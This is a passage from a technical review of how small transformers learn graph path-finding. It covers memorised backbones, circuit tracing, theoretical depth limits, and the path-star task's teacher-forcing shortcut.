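| 1 5 6 | wrong | wrong |

The second answer is what a model might write if it remembered the backbone and ignored the missing edge.

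In one experiment, the backbone had ten nodes, and the researchers removed 40% or 60% of its edges at random to make each prompt. Global accuracy reached 100% early in training, while local accuracy rose more slowly. The models learned the whole backbone before they learned to keep to the edges in the prompt. They learned faster when fewer edges were missing. The researchers attributed this to denser graphs being easier to memorise, but an answer from memory is also more likely to be valid when the prompt leaves out fewer edges.

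In another experiment, the backbone had 50 nodes, and each prompt listed every backbone edge between a subset of them. Global accuracy rose more slowly than with ten nodes, and local accuracy rose faster. Exist accuracy can never be lower than local accuracy, because every edge in the prompt is also in the backbone. Here it was higher, which Dai and colleagues find notable, and the gap means that the model sometimes used remembered edges that the prompt did not list.

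These models also wrote correct paths of more than ten edges after training on paths of three to five. This is weak evidence of long-range planning, because the backbones had densities of 0.2 or 0.4. Even at 0.2, each node has about ten outgoing edges and most nodes can reach most others in two steps, so a path of more than ten edges is a long detour. The researchers suggest that the models favour likely paths over short ones.

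### Between the prompt and the weights

The way the researchers make the subgraphs determines whether this set-up is closer to one where the graph is in the prompt or one where it is in the weights. If they remove edges at random, the model has to read the prompt to find out which remain. If they list every backbone edge between the chosen nodes, the nodes alone determine the edges. A model that has memorised the backbone can then use the prompt as a list of permitted nodes, without looking up any edges in it.

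Structural memorisation is therefore partly a product of the training data. Nearly every prompt for Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model contained a new random tree, so remembered edges would not have helped it, whereas *ALPINE*'s models could use only remembered edges. Relabelling the nodes in a prompt so that its edges contradict the backbone would test whether the backbone models read edges from the prompt or recall them from training. Only a model that reads them from the prompt would still find the path.

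Work on another task suggests that the two could use separate mechanisms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies small transformers trained on a finite set of Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the previous one. The models could memorise the chains or infer the rules from the prompt. The study identifies four algorithmic phases and finds strong evidence that a different sparse circuit governs each.

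### What a trace leaves out

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small, trained from scratch and far from real language models, and that the effects and limitations of circuit tracing need more thorough study. The second caveat matters more for the proposed common account, because an attribution graph takes the attention weights as given.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. In one of their examples, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the output came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended there because "Aunt" preceded it. An induction head does this, and the deduction heads that climb trees work in much the same way.

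In the backward climb on the example graph, the last position moves from the goal, 6, to 5 and then to 3. If the attention weights are fixed, the trace can follow the 3 back to the merged edge 3→5. But in an idealised version of this algorithm, nodes 5 and 6 affect the output only through the attention weights, so the trace would not show the edge 5→6 or the goal as causes, and would miss the search that found 3→5.

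*GraphGhost* concludes from its trace that the model differs from people, who explicitly retrieve relations and check connections. The trace cannot support that conclusion because it holds attention fixed and so does not explain retrieval.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a transcoder as wider than the layer it replaces, but the workshop paper's transcoders may have been narrower. They had 192 features for vectors of 96 numbers, and the feed-forward layers had 384 neurons if the models kept GPT-2's usual proportions. In a network this small, tracing the neurons directly might work just as well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features in larger models are "neurons in disguise", and that replacements built from neurons stayed closer to the original model's output.

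It is also unclear which kind of transcoder the workshop study used, because its appendix describes a cross-layer transcoder while *GraphGhost* describes one transcoder per layer. This uncertainty affects any claim about the layer in which tokens merge. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, on a small network whose true computation is known, that cross-layer transcoders can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. A toy example in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that ordinary transcoders can also imitate a layer through a mechanism different from the layer's own.

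The workshop paper does not report disabling the merged features in its models, though doing so would have been a direct check. *GraphGhost* disables parts of pretrained language models, but not of its path-finding model. It also warns that noisy attributions can produce missing or false connections.

### What token merging would rule out

A transformer computes its next token from the vector at the last position, so anything it uses from the prompt has to reach that position. Any model that reads a graph from the prompt must therefore do some merging. Edge binding, path merging and ISF all involve merging, and the traces are not enough to distinguish them.

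A model that found paths purely by lookup in its weights would refute token merging as a complete account, because it would use the start and the goal but none of the listed edges. Structural memorisation covers this case. Together, the two mechanisms cover both places a model can get an edge from, the prompt and the weights, so it is hard to think of a successful model that would contradict the pair. They are useful for describing where information comes from and where the model combines it, but they do not specify an algorithm.

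Even if one model used the same parts to find paths and shapes, that would be weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it seems. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks in five language models. Disabling the parts identified for a task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling those identified for another task. With a second way of selecting the parts, the difference was 5.4 points. Many of the parts served every task. A test for a mechanism shared by paths and shapes would therefore need an unrelated task as a control.

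A more specific account would have to explain the attention weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method for this about two months before the workshop paper. A head's score for a pair of positions, before softmax, depends on the product of their vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

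score(*t*, *u*) = sum over *i*, *j* of *a*ᵢ(*t*) · *a*ⱼ(*u*) · ( *f*ᵢᵀ *W* *f*ⱼ )

Here *a*ᵢ(*t*) is the activity of feature *i* at position *t*, *f*ᵢ is its direction, and *W* combines the head's query and key matrices. The full formula also has bias and error terms. On the "Aunt Sally" text, the method showed that some heads attended to "Sally" partly because of features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed those features in the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

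Applied to a model that predicts node 3 in the example graph, the same analysis could separate the accounts:

| Account | What the attention scores should show |
|---|---|
| Backward chaining | The last position holds 5 and matches an edge that ends at 5 |
| Path merging | Positions throughout the edge list match when their sets share a node |
| ISF, as in its proof | No match on particular nodes, because attention gathers the whole graph and the feed-forward layers do the matching |
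| Lookup in the weights | Attention goes to the goal, whatever edges the prompt lists |

Other tools could make the analysis easier. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the attention layers of a two-layer model with sparse components and recovers its induction circuit. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 to attend to fewer positions. In one example, this reduced the number of heads needed to account for 80% of the attribution from more than forty to five.

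Many traces still leave attention out. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes the attention patterns. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, also freezes them and calls explaining them "a separate, harder problem". The workshop paper's models use rotary position encoding, which changes how queries and keys match depending on where the tokens are, so features alone would not fully explain why a head selected one edge over another.

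## What depth and gradient training allow

Circuit tracing works back from a trained model to an algorithm. Theorists instead ask what any transformer with a given number of layers could compute, which can rule out an algorithm for a model that nobody has examined yet. A proof may show that a transformer can express an algorithm, meaning that suitable weights exist, and may also show that training finds those weights. Neither result shows that a particular trained model uses the algorithm, because a network often has more than one way to get the right answer.

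### Why depth grows with the logarithm of distance

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, compared transformers with massively parallel computation, a standard model for clusters of machines. Each machine holds a small part of the input. In every round, a machine can compute anything from its own memory, then exchange messages with the others, up to the size of that memory. A transformer's token positions correspond to machines and its layers to rounds. The researchers proved that transformers can simulate algorithms in this model with about one layer per round, and that these algorithms can simulate transformers in a number of rounds proportional to the number of layers.

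They then applied this to connectivity, which means determining which nodes in an undirected graph have a path between them. Let *D* be the largest distance between two connected nodes. A transformer can solve this problem with a number of layers proportional to log *D*, because each round can multiply the distance covered by the information stored at a node.

Whether narrow transformers could work with fewer layers depends on an unproved conjecture about telling apart two kinds of graph: one ring of *N* nodes, or two separate rings of *N*/2 nodes. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so the graphs look the same locally. If each round doubles the distance over which a node has information, a ring of a million nodes takes about 20 rounds. According to this one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, no procedure with small memories can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the conjecture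 is true, a narrow transformer also needs depth proportional to log *D*.

The proofs allow the feed-forward layers, and the maps that produce queries, keys and values, to compute any function of a single position's vector. They also assume that the vectors are much narrower than the input is long. The results describe how depth grows but don't specify the constants, so they don't determine how many layers a 16-node tree requires.

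A second task in the same paper is closer to path-finding, and its result is exact. In the *k*-hop task, a model finds the most recent earlier copy of the current token, moves to the token after that copy, and repeats this *k* times. We can write the route through the example graph as such a task by putting each edge's target first and adding the goal at the end:

`3 1 5 3 6 5 6`

From the final 6, the hops lead to 5, then 3, then 1, climbing from the goal to the start. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that a decoder-only transformer can make *k* hops with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers. Three layers are therefore enough for these three hops, while deduction heads working at a single position would need four. The causal mask does not block these hops because each leads to an earlier position. In a shuffled edge list, some hops would lead to later positions, which the mask would block.

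There is evidence for all three claims on this task. The researchers trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens, with up to 16 hops. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate hops in the construction, but this evidence is correlational.

### Directed edges and wider vectors

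Directed graphs are harder than undirected ones. Once an algorithm knows that two nodes in an undirected graph are connected, it can treat them as one node, so the problem shrinks each round. In a directed graph, node 3 may reach node 5 even if node 5 can't reach node 3, so the algorithm has to keep a separate set of reachable nodes for each node.

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) organizes this difference into a hierarchy of tasks. A single narrow layer can check whether an edge exists. Undirected connectivity takes logarithmic depth, with vectors that lengthen very slowly as the graph grows. For directed reachability and shortest paths, the known solutions with logarithmic depth need vectors of slightly more than √*N* numbers, where *N* is the total number of nodes and edges. In a dense graph, that is a little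 more than the number of nodes, which is about enough to hold one set of reachable nodes. The researchers did not establish how much depth narrower models would need.

They also proved that transformers can count triangles with depth proportional to only log log *N*, if the transformers may use extra blank tokens when the graph is dense. Triangles, one of the shapes in the extraction experiments, may therefore need much less depth than connectivity as graphs grow. This is a reason to doubt that paths and shapes must share a mechanism.

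A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't find paths in graphs of every size. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists the conjectures behind this limit. For directed graphs, the limit depends on L ≠ NL, the conjecture that machines with very little memory can solve more problems if they are allowed to guess. The limit for undirected graphs depends on a different conjecture.

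Very wide vectors remove these limits, because one position can then hold the whole graph. Yehudai and colleagues study the intermediate case, in which width grows linearly.

Sanford, Fatemi and their co-authors also trained models on GraphQA, a benchmark of questions about small graphs:

| Model | Training examples | Connectivity | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters, trained from scratch | 1,000 | 92.9% | 57.4% |
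| 60 million parameters, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| 11 billion parameters, pretrained | 1,000 | 98.4% | 92.8% |

They write that only the pretrained model came close to the best possible score on shortest paths, and they take this as support for the theory that the task needs a very large model. However, the small model did better than the pretrained one when it had more examples, so its weaker results on these graphs seem to have been due to too little data rather than too few parameters.

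### Why one layer is not enough to look up an edge

Ma and Sojoudi asked how large a transformer must be to find the one edge that leaves a given node. They measured size as heads × width × precision, the number of bits one layer can deliver to a single position. A one-layer model needs a size proportional to the number of edges, which is of order *N*² in a dense graph of *N* nodes.

In Ma and Sojoudi's proof, Alice has a list of *M* bits and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice has to send a single message without knowing which one he wants, so her message must contain about *M* bits. Ma and Sojoudi turn this problem into a graph with *M* edges. Alice's bits determine the targets of the edges, and Bob's choice determines which edge starts at the query node. In a one-layer model, the last position reads each target token before that token has received any information about its source. The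 targets' total contribution is therefore the same whatever Bob chooses, and Alice could send it as her message. If the model always answers correctly, that contribution must contain all *M* bits.

This gives a theoretical reason for edge binding. Once a first layer has bound the edges, a second layer can select the right one directly, and a size of order *N* log *N* is enough. Ma and Sojoudi used this to build a two-layer transformer that writes out a complete depth-first search. The saving they claim is in how much information each layer has to deliver, not in parameters or running time.

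Two heads in the second layer compete for the next node. The forward head raises the score of every node that the current node has an edge to, and lowers the score of every node already written. The backtracking head finds the steps into and out of the current node. Completed detours cancel out, which leaves a score only for the node from which the search first arrived. With weights of 2 for the forward head and 1 for the backtracking head, a search of the example graph goes like this:

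| Written so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points each for nodes 2 and 3 | none | 2 or 3 |
| 1 2 | 2 points for node 4 | 1 point for node 1 | 4 |
| 1 2 4 | none | 1 point for node 2 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 2 | none | 1 point for node 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 4 2 1 | 2 points for node 3 | none | 3 |

The model never uses the goal to choose a branch. It has to track which nodes it has visited, and *N* nodes allow 2^*N* different sets of visited nodes, so any exact method needs at least on the order of *N* bits of memory.

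### Looking ahead with more layers

With more layers, the model can check whether a child leads to the goal before moving to it. Ma and Sojoudi's construction for *k* layers (three or more) divides the work as follows:

1. Layer 1 binds the edges and copies the goal to every position.
2. Layer 2 gives each edge two sets: the nodes within one step of its source, and those within one step of its target. It also computes the scores for ordinary depth-first search.
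3. Each layer from 3 to *k* − 1 doubles the reach of both sets by merging them with the sets of the nodes they contain.
4. Layer *k* checks which unvisited children have the goal in their sets. If there are any, the model moves to the first of them in numerical order. Otherwise it continues the ordinary search.

The resulting horizon is 1 + 2^(*k*−3) edges from the current node, which is 2 for three layers, 3 for four, 5 for five and 9 for six. In the example graph, the goal is three edges from node 1. That is beyond a three-layer model's horizon, so the model moves to node 2 by default and has to back out of the dead end. A four-layer model goes straight to node 3.

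The doubling resembles the pattern that Saparov and colleagues found in trained models. Neither those models nor this construction has a causal mask. The construction's attention also has no softmax, so a position that matches several edges adds their sets instead of averaging them. It tests only whether the goal is within range, so it may choose a longer route over a shorter one.

Ma and Sojoudi supply proofs of all their theoretical results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. These proofs establish that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not how well those assumptions describe a trained transformer.

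### What training finds in the two-layer model

Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can find the two-layer search, though with most of the model fixed in advance. They set by hand the first layer and what each of the second layer's two heads copies, and trained only the matrices that determine where those heads attend.

All the training graphs have the same shape, a short chain leading to a node with several children. The search visits each child in turn, returning to that node after each one, then backs up one step along the chain. Training averages over every way of labelling the nodes, so it treats all labels alike. As a result, if the four trained matrices start in a symmetric form, eight numbers are enough to describe them.

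Ma and Sojoudi proved that the forward head's strength then grows as 2 log *t* with training time *t*, and the backtracking head's as log *t*, so the forward head outweighs the backtracking head whenever an unvisited child exists. The error falls towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes, even though the model was trained on only one graph shape. It falls most slowly for steps back to the root, which never occur in the part of the search used for training.

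The proof requires small starting values with a slight difference between certain entries. If all the entries are equal, the backtracking head may never become active, depending on what value the calculation uses for the derivative of ReLU at zero.

In an experiment with 16 nodes, two measures of the forward head's strength grew at rates of 1.97 and 2.00, close to the predicted 2, and both measures of the backtracking head's strength grew at 0.99, close to the predicted 1. The researchers tested the model on 64,325 search positions from 300 random graphs. Getting the last positions right took about 500 times as long as getting all the others right. In those last positions, the current node also had an edge back to the node the search had come from, so both heads raised that node's score.

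Ma and Sojoudi write in their discussion of related work that this result shows training can reach the *k*-layer construction with its growing horizon. But the theorem covers only the two-layer model, which doesn't look ahead, and their main experiments test the same model. For the deeper construction, they prove only that suitable weights exist.

### Written steps in place of layers

A model needs only one layer to write out a path from goal to root if its input already joins the two ends of each edge. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues give the model one vector per edge, containing both parent and child. A single head then finds the edge whose child is the current node and outputs its parent. This is consistent with Ma and Sojoudi's lower bound, which applies when source and target are separate tokens,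 and with Maltoni and Ferrara's finding that a two-layer model learned to write paths from leaf to root when it had to join the ends of each edge itself.

Writing the path from root to goal takes a second head and twice as many steps. On the example graph, the model would write the edges (6, 5), (5, 3) and (3, 1), and then (1, 3), (3, 5) and (5, 6). The first head follows the path. The second keeps track of the direction and switches it when the model reaches the root. The model never has to choose between node 1's children, because it has already written the route in reverse. This task is easier than the one Brinkmann and colleagues set, in which the first token of the answer had to be the correct child.

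Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds both solutions starting from weights of zero. They trained only the matrices that control attention and assumed the embeddings of different nodes are orthogonal. The training trees were perfect binary trees of a fixed depth, but the learned rule also works on other trees with labels from the same set. In experiments, the error approached zero on 1,024 test trees of various depths, with up to three children per node.

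A transformer with too few layers must make up for the missing ones by writing out intermediate steps. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that a one-layer model of modest size must write at least *k* extra tokens to make *k* hops.

A model can also repeat its layers without writing anything. In *Unrolled Flow Models for Reasoning*, Izermine, Bai and colleagues (2026) constructed a two-layer model that repeatedly updates a hidden vector before answering. Each update extends the set of nodes reached from the start by one edge, so a more distant goal needs more updates but no more weights. They state that the construction does not show that training would find such a model.

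Izermine and colleagues then trained a related model on ProsQA, a set of questions about which of two nodes is reachable. The model's accuracy rose from 12% with one update to about 97% with more updates. Reachable nodes had higher scores than unreachable ones in the intermediate vectors, as they would in the construction. They note that this resemblance does not establish that the trained model uses the constructed algorithm.

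### Connectivity up to a distance of 3^L

Ye and colleagues found the exact limit for one simplified architecture, the disentangled transformer. Its input is the adjacency matrix *A* of an undirected graph with *n* nodes, one row per node, in which every node also counts as its own neighbour. Each layer appends its output to the existing vectors instead of adding it:

*h*₀ = [*I*, *A*]

*h*_ℓ = [*h*_ℓ₋₁ , (1/*n*) · ReLU(*h*_ℓ₋₁ *W*_ℓ *h*_ℓ₋₁ᵀ) · *h*_ℓ₋₁]

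Here *I* is the identity matrix and *W*_ℓ contains the trained weights. The model predicts whether a path connects each pair of nodes.

If *W*_ℓ is also an identity matrix, two nodes attend to each other whenever the sets of nodes they hold overlap. When each set extends *r* steps from its node, two nodes with overlapping sets can be 2*r* steps apart. The first node then copies the second's set, which extends another *r* steps, so the first node's reach becomes 3*r* steps. After *L* layers, a node reaches everything within 3^*L* steps.

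If edge directions are ignored, the example graph is the chain 4–2–1–3–5–6. Before the first layer, node 1 holds {1, 2, 3} and node 5 holds {3, 5, 6}. The sets share node 3, so the first layer copies node 5's set to node 1, which shows that node 1 is connected to node 6, three steps away. Connecting nodes 4 and 6, which are five steps apart, requires a second layer.

This limit is tight. Ye and colleagues proved that, for any non-negative weights, the model fails on some graph with a largest distance of 3^*L* + 1. In their experiments, two-layer models predicted reliably up to distance 9 and three-layer models up to distance 27. A standard two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to distance 9.

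### Why deep graphs teach a shortcut

The two-layer models that failed on a pair of ten-node chains were not short of capacity, because the ends of such a chain are nine steps apart. To explain why training had not found the algorithm, Ye and colleagues proved that non-negative weights that treat all node labels alike must split into two parts. When the first layer compares the adjacency rows of nodes *u* and *v*, the score before scaling is

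score(*u*, *v*) = *a* · (number of shared neighbours) + *b* · degree(*u*) · degree(*v*)

where a node's degree is its number of neighbours, including itself. The first term is the local channel, which builds up paths. The second is the global channel, which ignores how the graph is connected and gives a positive score to every pair, most of all when both nodes have many neighbours. Well-connected nodes in a random graph usually do have a path between them, so this shortcut often works. It fails on two separate clusters in which every node has many neighbours.

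Both channels grow early in training, when most of the errors are on easy pairs. What happens next depends on the loss. If φ is the probability that the model gives to a connection, the derivative of the loss with respect to a pair's score is α for an unconnected pair and α(1 − 1/φ) for a connected one, where α is a positive constant. Training lowers a score whose derivative is positive:

| Pair | Probability of a connection | Derivative |
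|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | any | α |
| Connected | 0.99 | −0.01α |
| Connected | 0.01 | −99α |

When every connected pair is within 3^*L* steps, the local channel can raise all their probabilities close to 1. Their derivatives then almost vanish, while the unconnected pairs keep lowering *b* towards zero. If two connected nodes are further apart, the local channel can't link them, so the pair's probability stays low and its derivative stays large. Only the global channel can reduce this error. Training on enough such pairs therefore strengthens the shortcut, even though the algorithm would be right at every shorter distance.

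A few training graphs beyond the limit do no harm. In one experiment, a model still got every pair right on the two-chain test as long as the local channel made up more than about 90% of its weights (by squared size). Training graphs can also be too shallow. A one-layer model can handle distances up to 3, but it did not learn a general solution when no training graph had a distance above 2.

### How far six layers reach

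| Method | Reach with six layers | Input | Causal mask | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining at one position | 5 | edge list of a tree | yes | causal tests on a trained model |
| Construction by Ma and Sojoudi | 9 | edge list of a directed graph | no | proof that weights exist |
| *k*-hop construction by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky | 31 | sequence with one link per token | yes | proof, and trained models up to 16 hops |
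| Path merging with the largest possible merges | 32 | edge list of a directed graph | no | smaller merges in trained models |
| Connectivity model by Ye and colleagues | 3^6 = 729 | adjacency matrix of an undirected graph | no | proof, and trained three-layer models up to 27 |

Backward chaining covers the shortest distance because a single position follows one edge per layer. The other methods use many positions in parallel, so each layer can multiply the distance covered.

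The gap between 9 and 729 has two causes. Ma and Sojoudi's model uses three of its six layers to bind edges, form the first sets and choose a child. The other three layers double its reach to 8, and the step to the child adds one. The connectivity model receives the edges already arranged in a matrix and only has to output whether each pair is connected, so all six layers can extend its reach. Six doublings would give a reach of 64, but each layer triples the reach instead, which gives 729.

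This tripling works only if edges have no direction. In the directed example, node 3 starts with the set {3, 5} and node 5 with {5, 6}. The sets overlap, so node 5 would copy node 3's set, which would wrongly mark node 3 as reachable from node 5. The vectors also double in width with every layer, so after six layers each node's vector has 128 numbers for every node in the graph.

These limits rule out less in trained models than they might seem to. Cohen and colleagues' two-layer models wrote paths too long for two layers to find by backward chaining at one position. Their vectors had more numbers than the graphs had edges, so one vector might hold most of the graph, and bounds for narrow models constrain them little. Models that store a graph in their weights, as in *ALPINE*, avoid the limits because they can look up reachability recorded during training.

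Other failures come from training. Xu and colleagues' eight-layer models, for example, failed on stars with four-edge branches. The training graphs were within the models' capacity, so the failure more likely came from a lack of easy cases. Ye and colleagues' models did have easy cases, since they learned from every pair of nodes in a graph, including neighbours.

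## Shortcuts that pass for path-finding

A model can answer many path questions correctly, and fit its training data almost perfectly, without having learned to search. Such a model contains circuits that help produce its answers, but no search mechanism. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed their star-shaped "path-star" graph to show how this can happen.

### The path-star task

Adding an edge 4→7 turns the example graph into a path-star graph. The number of equally long arms, *d*, is two here:

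```
1 → 2 → 4 → 7
1 → 3 → 5 → 6
```

The prompt lists the edges in random order, then gives the start (always the centre) and the goal (always the end of an arm). The model has to write the whole path, so for goal 6 the answer is `1 3 5 6`. For each size of star, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 examples with random node labels and tested them on new examples of the same size, so a failure can't come from larger or differently shaped test graphs.

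### What training gives away

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, predicting each token of an answer with all the correct earlier tokens in their input. When the model predicts node 5, its input already contains `1 3`, so it only has to follow one edge, which an induction head can do. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that appeared to do sums but relied on its handler's unconscious signals. The cheat works for every node except the first one after the centre.

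Once the model has learned to follow edges, the later nodes contribute almost nothing to the loss, so only one node per path still provides a training signal. Predicting that node takes a chain of lookups from the goal back to the centre. A single wrong lookup makes the result arbitrary, so training does not reward a chain that is nearly right. If the model could use any of *c* operations at each of *l* steps, it would have to search *c*ˡ combinations, or 10,000 for ten operations and four steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan list exceptions to this argument. For example, the search is much shorter if the model tends to repeat one operation at every step, and the argument may not hold if the model can work on all the steps in parallel.

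A model that guesses the first node and then follows edges writes the correct path with probability

P(correct path) = 1/*d* × 1 × 1 × … = 1/*d*

Other measures make the same model look much better. On a star with two arms and 20 nodes on each path, counting the centre, the model predicts 18 of the 19 nodes after the centre with certainty, so its average loss per node is only (ln 2)/19, or about 0.036. It predicts 97% of the nodes correctly when given the correct earlier nodes, but writes only half of the full paths correctly.

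### Scores no better than guessing

These are the percentages that Bachmann and Nagarajan report for GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model that they trained further on each version of the task:

| Arms | Nodes on a path | Guessing (1/*d*) | Ordinary training | First node only | Path written backward | Answer hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
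| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

After ordinary training, accuracy was close to 1/*d* in every row. A small transformer and a Mamba model (a recurrent architecture), both trained from scratch, did no better. Yet on most stars the models fitted the training examples perfectly, so they must have memorised the first node for each example.

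The researchers checked that the models followed edges by supplying a random neighbour of the centre as the first step. On stars with up to ten arms, GPT-2 Large then followed that arm to its end at least 99.7% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. On stars with 20 arms, it did so 0% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with its writing 3.5% of whole paths correctly on such stars, which also requires following edges.

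Accuracy in the "first node only" column stayed at the level of guessing, so the first node is hard to learn even without the cheat. If the cheat itself had drawn the model away from a solution it could otherwise learn, removing the later nodes from the task should have raised accuracy. The cheat does harm because the model uses it to predict the later nodes, and so loses a training signal that could have helped it learn parts of the search.

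The last two columns show the remedies. Writing the path backward, which needs no search, worked on all five stars. Hiding the answer means replacing the supplied path with copies of a dummy token, so the model has to predict every node from the prompt alone. This worked for GPT-2 Large on three of the five stars. The small transformer succeeded only on the simplest star, and Mamba on none. In most of the failures, the models could not even fit the training data. In a successful run on the star with five arms, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests the model learned the path backward from the goal.

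### Changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two million examples and 11 runs per setting. Decoder-only models never learned the original task, even with two arms. They succeeded in every run when the question came before the graph and the edges of each arm stayed together in order. But Frydenlund pointed out in 2025 that this format creates another shortcut, because the first node of an arm always comes a fixed number of tokens before the last. A model can therefore find the first node by counting back from the goal.

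The 2024 study also proved that a decoder-only transformer can solve the task with fully shuffled edges, so the difficulty lies in learning the solution during training. That solution is complicated because the causal mask forces the model to use different rules depending on whether the next edge comes earlier or later in the list.

In the 2025 study, Frydenlund found several changes that let decoder-only models learn small stars with shuffled edges:

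| Change during training | On the example star |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some of the supplied nodes | The model predicts 5 without seeing the 3 before it |
| Rank all the nodes still to come | After node 1, the model must score 3 above 5 and 5 above 6 |
| Name any node of the arm in the question | The question gives 5 instead of 6 |
| Mix arms of different lengths | Some stars have shorter arms |
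| Train on trees, test on stars | The correct arm has side branches, so there are more choices |

All of these changes add easier versions of the search. For instance, to predict node 5 without seeing node 3, the model has to step back once from node 6, and one more step back takes it to node 3. Mixing arm lengths helps even though it leaves the cheat available, so Frydenlund concludes that the cheat doesn't have to be removed if the model also gets easier searches to learn from. Frydenlund explains the success of Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs the same way. None of the changes removed the difficulty with larger graphs.

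The training data also affect the results. Frydenlund's 2025 models trained on a constant supply of new graphs. When training returned to a fixed dataset, a larger set of labels and a question placed after the graph, naming any node of the arm worked in only 3 of 20 runs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes the lower scores of two methods in its comparison to its use of a fixed set of 200,000 examples, whereas the original papers had used new graphs in every batch.

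Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, got ordinary next-token training to work in most of their settings. They used up to 50 million new examples and trained the models to predict the prompt tokens as well. Without that second change, the models failed on the same number of examples. This benefit is surprising because the labels are random, and the researchers don't fully explain it. More data alone does not seem to be enough, since Frydenlund's smaller models failed on the unmodified task after 100 million examples.

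In Trainin and colleagues' successful runs, accuracy rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. They interpret the first jump as learning to follow single edges and the second as learning to look ahead. A model on the plateau would then be in the state that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe, but only temporarily. (When the graph is in the weights, ordinary training can succeed even on a huge star, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues found.)

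### A gradient that points the wrong way

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, offer an explanation of why the first node is so hard to learn. They analyse a simplified two-layer transformer on a star with two arms of two edges each. With arms 1→2→4 and 1→3→6, a prompt could be

`3 6 1 2 1 3 2 4 6 1`

The last two tokens are the goal and the centre, and the answer is 3. The model can find it by copying and matching:

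1. In layer 1, every position copies the token before it. The last position receives the goal, 6, and the 6 in the edge 3→6 receives 3.
2. In layer 2, the last position looks for a 6 in the edge list and copies the 3 stored there.

This is edge binding followed by one step of backward chaining. At the start of ordinary training, however, layer 2 attends equally to all positions, so the output is an average of whatever layer 1 has copied. Layer 1 can then make 3 more likely by attending to positions that might hold the answer. The answer is somewhere in the edge list and never in the second-to-last position, which always holds the goal. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient therefore pushes layer 1 away from copying the previous token, even though the solution requires that copying.

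Multi-token prediction adds the task of predicting the node after next, which here is the goal. In the simplified model, this prediction comes directly from layer 1. The goal is always in the second-to-last position, so layer 1 learns to copy the previous token, and layer 2 can then learn the matching step.

The result about ordinary training concerns the gradient's direction at the initial weights, so it does not prove that training can never recover. Trainin and colleagues' models show that larger transformers can. Huang and colleagues also set by hand which layer each prediction reads, after seeing the same pattern in trained models.

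Their experiments with standard transformers fit the explanation. On stars with two arms and five nodes per path, accuracy with ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data they used, while predicting one extra token gave 100% with 500,000 examples. In another task, every node before the goal had two children, so the cheat no longer worked. There, ordinary training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. This suggests that multi-token prediction does more than block the cheat. However, the researchers caution that, with enough data, large models may memorise every possible problem in this small task.

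### A perfect score without looking ahead

A model can produce whole paths with near-perfect accuracy without having made the hard choice. Trainin and colleagues also trained discrete diffusion models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in its tokens in any order. These models needed far fewer examples than ordinary transformers. They filled in the path from the goal back to the centre, so when they reached the first node after the centre, its successor was already in place and only one edge fitted.

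Two more tests support this explanation. When the task was to predict only the first node after the centre, the diffusion models needed about as many examples as ordinary models did. On stars with two arms of 20 nodes, a trained diffusion model got 99.96% of nodes right when it filled in one at a time, 76% with four at a time and 36% with eight. Trainin and colleagues conclude that these models found an efficient shortcut and did not learn to look ahead.

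### Testing where there is a choice

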